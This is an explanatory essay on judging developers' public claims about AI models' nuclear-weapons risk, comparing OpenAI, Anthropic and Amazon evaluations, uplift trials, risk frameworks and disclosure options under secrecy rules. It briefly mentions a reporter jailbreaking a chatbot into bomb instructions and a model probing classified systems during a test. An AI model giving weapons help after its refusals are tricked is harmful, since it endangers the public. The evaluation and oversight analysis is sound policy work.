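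## Judging a published claim about a model's nuclear risk

People who know what a model can reveal about nuclear weapons can share little more than a general warning, so the public relies mostly on short statements from developers. Similar statements can rest on very different work. A finding of "no meaningful uplift" might come from weapons scientists who compared the model's answers with classified information, or from a company that tested it with questions written from public sources.

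### Five questions to ask

| Question | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Who judged? | People who can tell a correct answer from a plausible one, and whether they work for the developer |
| With what access? | Which version of the model they had, whether it could refuse, and whether they had the classified record |
| What did they measure? | Accuracy, refusals, sensitivity or uplift, for which users and which part of the problem |
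| What did they withhold? | Questions, answers, results, or the fact that a test took place |
| Who could contradict them? | Someone who has the means to check the claim and is free to publish |

Asking the questions in this order saves time, because the other four matter much less if the judges could not have recognized a dangerous answer. The last question is needed because a claim can do well on the first four and still be wrong, and readers can count on hearing about the mistake only if someone is able to find it and allowed to report it.

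Alarming claims need the same treatment. If a reporter tricks a chatbot and writes that it explained how to build a bomb, she has shown that its refusals failed. But she has also assumed that the explanation was correct, which she probably can't judge.

### Three statements from 2025 and 2026

| | OpenAI on deep research, February 2025 | Anthropic on its classifier, August 2025 | Amazon on a pre-release model, July 2026 |
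|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | It could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear weapon | It caught 94.8% of concerning prompts and flagged no benign ones | It gave non-experts no material nuclear uplift |
| Who judged | OpenAI, using questions by one nuclear engineer | Anthropic and NNSA | Experts on nuclear technology and on terrorism or crime |
| Access | Public information only | NNSA had the classified record | An unreleased model; clearances not required |
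| What they measured | Mainly exam scores | Whether a program labeled invented prompts as NNSA expected | The quality of plans to obtain and smuggle nuclear material |
| What they withheld | The questions and the answer key | The prompts and the risk indicators | The participants' plans |
| Who could contradict them | Engineers with their own questions, on civilian subjects | NNSA staff, but not in public | Another team that repeated the trial |

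Anyone who repeats OpenAI's conclusion without its caution about classified information is making a stronger claim than OpenAI did.

Anthropic's statement had the best-informed judges of the three, but it is about a monitoring program, not what Claude knows. Anthropic also made a looser claim in the same announcement, that early data suggested the classifier "works well with real Claude conversations". It judged this by itself and gave no figures, and outsiders can't check the claim because the conversations are private, so it deserves less weight than the 94.8% figure.

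The Amazon claim comes from the largest of these studies, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues recruited more than 500 people with little relevant training to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks on paper. Some used an unreleased AI model, and others had only an ordinary search engine. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which ones had been written with the model's help.

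Participants in the chemical and biological parts of the study had to plan how to produce a weapon, but the 135 people in the nuclear part planned only how to obtain weapons-usable material and smuggle it across a border. The researchers reasoned that beginners' courses teach little about weapon design, and that theft and smuggling are the main nuclear danger from novices. The choice is sensible for that group, but a finding of "no nuclear uplift" leaves open whether the model could help anyone design or make a weapon. The narrower task probably also explains why the researchers could publish the results, since an expert can grade a smuggling plan from knowledge of policing and radiation, little of which is likely to be Restricted Data (RD).

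To count as "material," the model's help had to be statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons and worth at least 10% of the scoring range. It had to meet these criteria both when people wrote a plan from scratch with the model and when they used the model to improve a plan they had already written, so a real benefit in only one setting would not have counted.

A study of this size can also miss a real benefit. Suppose the model truly raised a score by 10 points out of 100. If scores typically varied by about 20 points from person to person and the researchers made 20 comparisons (both numbers are invented), a study with 46 people using the model from the start and 89 without it would detect that benefit only about 40% of the time. So the finding rules out very large effects on smuggling plans more firmly than moderate ones.

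Other results from the nuclear part were less reassuring. Experts rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's or better in 26% of the 91 plans it helped with, well above the study's 10% threshold for expert-level instruction. But technical experts estimated a plan's chance of success at 8% on average, and operational experts at 14%, both below the study's threshold of 17%. That threshold came from 23 known thefts or transfers of high-threat nuclear material. The authorities had recovered the material in 19, leaving four possible successes. This is thin evidence, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 37%, and the data would not include a theft that nobody discovered.

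Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only in the radiological part, which concerns spreading radioactive material or exposing people to it without a nuclear explosion. Amazon changed the model's training and content filter, and the model then passed a retest. A headline about "CBRN uplift" or "nuclear risk" could refer to this kind of finding, so a reader should check whether the finding concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risk.

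### What developers now publish

In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear threats and moved them, along with radiological ones, to a new list of "Research Categories". These are areas that could cause severe harm but don't yet meet its criteria for tracking, and for which it is still developing threat models and tests. When it released o3 and o4-mini that month, OpenAI gave the American and British government institutes early access to test hacking, biological and other skills, but neither institute's list included nuclear knowledge.

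OpenAI named nuclear weapons again in May 2026, when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats as one of four categories of systemic risk and sorts models into three tiers within it. Tier 1 covers minimal or minor help of any kind. Tier 2 covers meaningful help for novices with known biological or chemical threats, and the definition and examples of Tier 3 also come from biology. Neither higher tier describes serious nuclear help, so a model could become much better at helping with nuclear weapons without meeting OpenAI's definition of either one.

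OpenAI's explanation is that the information needed to build a working weapon is extensive and classified, that fissile material and special equipment are hard to get, and that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context". The second reason is about the risk itself, but the third is about whether a company can measure it, and a risk that a company can't measure may be large or small. The first reason is weaker than it seems, because classified information can also be public, and in the Nth Country Experiment young physicists produced a design from the open literature alone.

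Anthropic's publications have a similar gap. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) assesses four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI models, and automated research. Anthropic says it chose a small number of especially important risks and handles legal definitions of catastrophic risk in separate documents, but it gives no specific reason for leaving out nuclear weapons. One appendix is redacted, including its title, but readers can't infer anything about nuclear weapons from that.

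The summary of Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 again gives thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but none for nuclear weapons (Anthropic, 2026). It lists weapons development among the fields in which AI could speed up research dangerously, but Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was far from replacing its senior researchers. The lack of a nuclear threshold doesn't show that Anthropic has stopped testing for nuclear risk. In 2025 the company said that it was continuing its evaluations with NNSA, and that nuclear secrecy makes the subject hard for "a private company acting alone" to assess.

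| Developer | Where nuclear risk stands | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A research category since 2025; part of CBRN in its 2026 legal framework, with no higher tier described for it | Secrecy, physical barriers, and the need for a classified setting |
| Anthropic | Outside the four categories of its February 2026 Risk Report | The report covers only its highest-priority risks |
| Amazon | Part of a single CBRN threshold | It tests non-experts, for whom it considers theft and smuggling the main risk |

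*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* gives Amazon's threshold as expert-level, interactive instruction that would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon. Google DeepMind's framework also covers all four kinds of weapon, according to a comparison of company policies by Gupta and colleagues. Naming nuclear weapons in a threshold commits a company to consider the risk, but it doesn't show that the company's tests cover it. Amazon's CBRN benchmark for Nova 2.0 Lite, for example, consisted of biology and chemistry questions.

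Companies also measure uplift against different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, Amazon's trial used a search engine, and Meta's baseline includes textbooks, the internet and existing AI. Including existing AI can hide a gradual increase. If each of five successive models adds 5 points to what a user can do, and the company worries only about a gain of 10 points over existing AI, no single release will cause concern, even though the fifth model puts users 25 points above where they were before the first.

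### How much a model could help

One side of the dispute argues that the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is fissile material, not knowledge, since the basic physics has been public for decades. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the focus on CBRN weapons "hypothetical and narrow" and argue that it has drawn attention away from the military's present use of AI for surveillance and targeting. Their argument gives a reason to worry more about those uses, but it doesn't establish how much a model could help a weapons program.

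The other side stresses the practical know-how that books leave out. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that models could replace some of the skilled people a program needs, including in the production of fissile material. They expect models to gain this ability as a side effect, because companies have strong reasons to build models that are good at all of science, even though nobody has a commercial reason to build an AI for bomb designers. VCDNP's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025), from a nonproliferation center in Vienna, raises a milder concern, that a model might be a valuable resource for people seeking a weapon of mass destruction.

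The two sides are often talking about different users. This example uses invented numbers and assumes that a weapon requires two things, the material and a workable design.

| User | Chance of getting the material | Chance of a workable design, without and with the model | Overall chance, without and with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 0.1% | 10%, 30% | 0.01%, 0.03% |
| State with a nuclear industry | 50% | 60%, 80% | 30%, 40% |

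The model triples the small group's chances, but they remain tiny because the group still has no material. The state's chances rise by only a third, but this adds far more to the likelihood that a new nuclear power will appear. Developers' tests focus on novices, so they provide little evidence about the state in the second row.

Allison and Herzog add that AI could also make nuclear material easier to get, by helping a state hide its work from inspectors. If that raised the state's chance of getting the material from 50% to 60%, its overall chance with the AI model would be 48%. Their formal model of this subtracts the world's ability to detect a secret program from a state's ability to conceal one. It starts with concealment at 20 and detection at 50, then lets concealment improve quickly and detection improve in occasional jumps. They chose these values to reflect the view that detection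 is currently ahead, and they warn that the resulting index isn't a prediction. The index shows what would follow if AI helped concealment more than detection, but it isn't evidence that AI does.

They also respond to the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, who argues that states may struggle to absorb new technology into nuclear programs, as they have in the past. They reply that chatbots are so widely used that a state's engineers will already know how to work with them, much as Ukraine's drone racers became the core of its military drone units. One weakness of this comparison is that a drone pilot finds out within seconds whether something works, while a weapons engineer may follow a chatbot's wrong answer for months. How much a model helps a state therefore depends on how often it is right where public sources conflict.

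Outsiders can settle some of this dispute by studying how well countries guard nuclear material, testing models on civilian engineering, and running trials with novices on tasks that involve no secrets. But they can't establish whether a model's advice on a weapons problem would work, whether any of its answers contain RD, or how many months the advice would save a particular state. Former weapons officials who speak publicly on either side don't resolve these points, because the rules stop them from citing the evidence needed to check their claims.

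### How far biology is a guide

The same companies publish much more about biological weapons, where experts without clearances can grade a model's answers and report their findings. None of the ten earlier trials and expert assessments that Gupta and colleagues list was specifically about nuclear weapons. Nine dealt mainly or only with biology, and one combined the four kinds of weapon.

The public can see that the biology results conflict. According to the same list, Arora and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks. Hong and colleagues (2026) put 153 novices in a real laboratory with models from mid-2025 and found no significant benefit on the main outcome, only modest gains at intermediate steps. Other scientists can examine both trials and debate whether skill on computer-based tasks carries over to laboratory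 work.

Developers can also disclose when a risk judgment was close. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It added that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced groups. If NNSA reached a similarly close judgment about a model and nuclear weapons, the public might never learn of it.

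Interpreting a test still takes judgment when the results are public. In the Amazon trial, technical experts put the average chance that a biological plan would cause mass casualties at 2.6%, and operational experts put it at 19.6%. The researchers' rule was to use the lower figure, and only that one was below their 4% threshold. Readers can object to that rule because the researchers published both numbers. Reporting in biology is often less complete, though. Gupta and colleagues cite a review that found no developer's report met a full set of standards for reporting chemical and biological tests.

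Tests of nuclear risk can use the same methods as tests of biological risk, such as control groups, blind grading and thresholds set in advance, but a model's score in one field is a poor guide to its score in another. In the Amazon trial, experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% of the biological plans it helped with, 26% of the nuclear ones, and nearly 70% of the chemical and radiological ones. The obstacles to building a weapon also differ. A biological weapon doesn't require anything as scarce as fissile material, so lack of knowledge may be a larger part of the obstacle. The law differs too, because new biological findings aren't automatically secret, although biologists often choose to withhold dangerous details.

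### Remedies and the no-comment rule

An auditor independent of both the developer and NNSA could get a clearance, repeat some of the tests and read the results. The no-comment rule would also bind the auditor, who couldn't tell the public which answers were right. The auditor could probably report on the process, such as whether the testers had an unrestricted version of the model, spent enough time on it, and reached a conclusion that their evidence supported. That wouldn't confirm a public claim about weapons, so the public would still have to trust the auditor's word, though the auditor would have less reason to mislead them. As with any outside check on nuclear tests, it would be hard to find qualified people who don't come from NNSA or its contractors.

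A test of AI hacking shows what can happen when nobody has an authorized way to report the results. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), told a hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems, "not in weeks but in hours". AP's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) then gave a more modest account from an unnamed official, who said the model had found some vulnerabilities within hours but hadn't necessarily been able to exploit them. NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, leaving the public with two accounts of a classified result and no official willing to say which was accurate.

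That month the administration also ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company disabled both for everyone. AP reported that more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives objected, saying the Mythos models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". They could make that comparison because many of them regularly used rival models for the same work. If the government restricted a model over its nuclear knowledge, experts without clearances couldn't make such a comparison, and those with clearances couldn't publish one.

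NNSA could announce that a model's nuclear risk was low, medium or high without giving a score. One announcement would reveal little, at most about 1.6 bits if the three bands were equally likely. But changes in the rating between versions could reveal more. Suppose a developer retrains a model with one additional book on weapons, changes nothing else, and the rating rises from low to high. Anyone who knew about the added book would have good reason to think it was accurate.

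A "high" rating might also count as a comment under GEN-16, DOE's no-comment bulletin, because it would point people to a possible source of secrets. If NNSA published only the reassuring ratings, people would read its silence about a model as a warning, for the same reason that selective denials give secrets away. The safest rating system would report uplift rather than accuracy, in wide bands and on a fixed schedule, for every model NNSA tests. Even then, a "high" rating would advertise the model to the people NNSA worries about, unless the developer fixed or withdrew it first. DOE could authorize such announcements, but an individual scientist couldn't.

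Developers and NNSA could publish how they test without publishing what they find. They could disclose the model's version, whether it could refuse requests, how many testers took part, their backgrounds, the hours they spent, and the result that would lead them to delay a release. This approach fits the no-comment rule best, as long as they describe the subjects broadly, because a detailed list of test topics would itself indicate which topics matter. It would let a reader answer three of the five questions for most claims, and part of a fourth.

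A published release rule reveals part of the test result. If a developer promises to release a model only when cleared testers find little uplift, and then releases it, the public can infer that the testers found little. This tells the public no more than it needs to know and reveals nothing about any particular answer. A developer could still break its promise or quietly change the rule after seeing the result, so publishing the rule works better with an independent auditor.

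**Declassifying obsolete information** is the only one of the four that would let uncleared people do the grading, because a tester could confidently put the released facts in an answer key. But the facts that DOE can most safely release, such as old deployments and stockpile numbers, are also the least useful for judging whether a model could help build a weapon.

Outsiders could make more use of declassification by asking today's models questions on which public sources disagree, storing the answers, and grading them whenever DOE releases the relevant fact. Over several years, they might learn how often a model picks the correct account before anyone has confirmed it. The released facts wouldn't be a random sample, so the result would be only a rough guide to the subjects that remain secret. A foreign weapons program could do the same, and if the models were right most of the time, it would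 have a reason to trust them on the questions DOE still refuses to answer.
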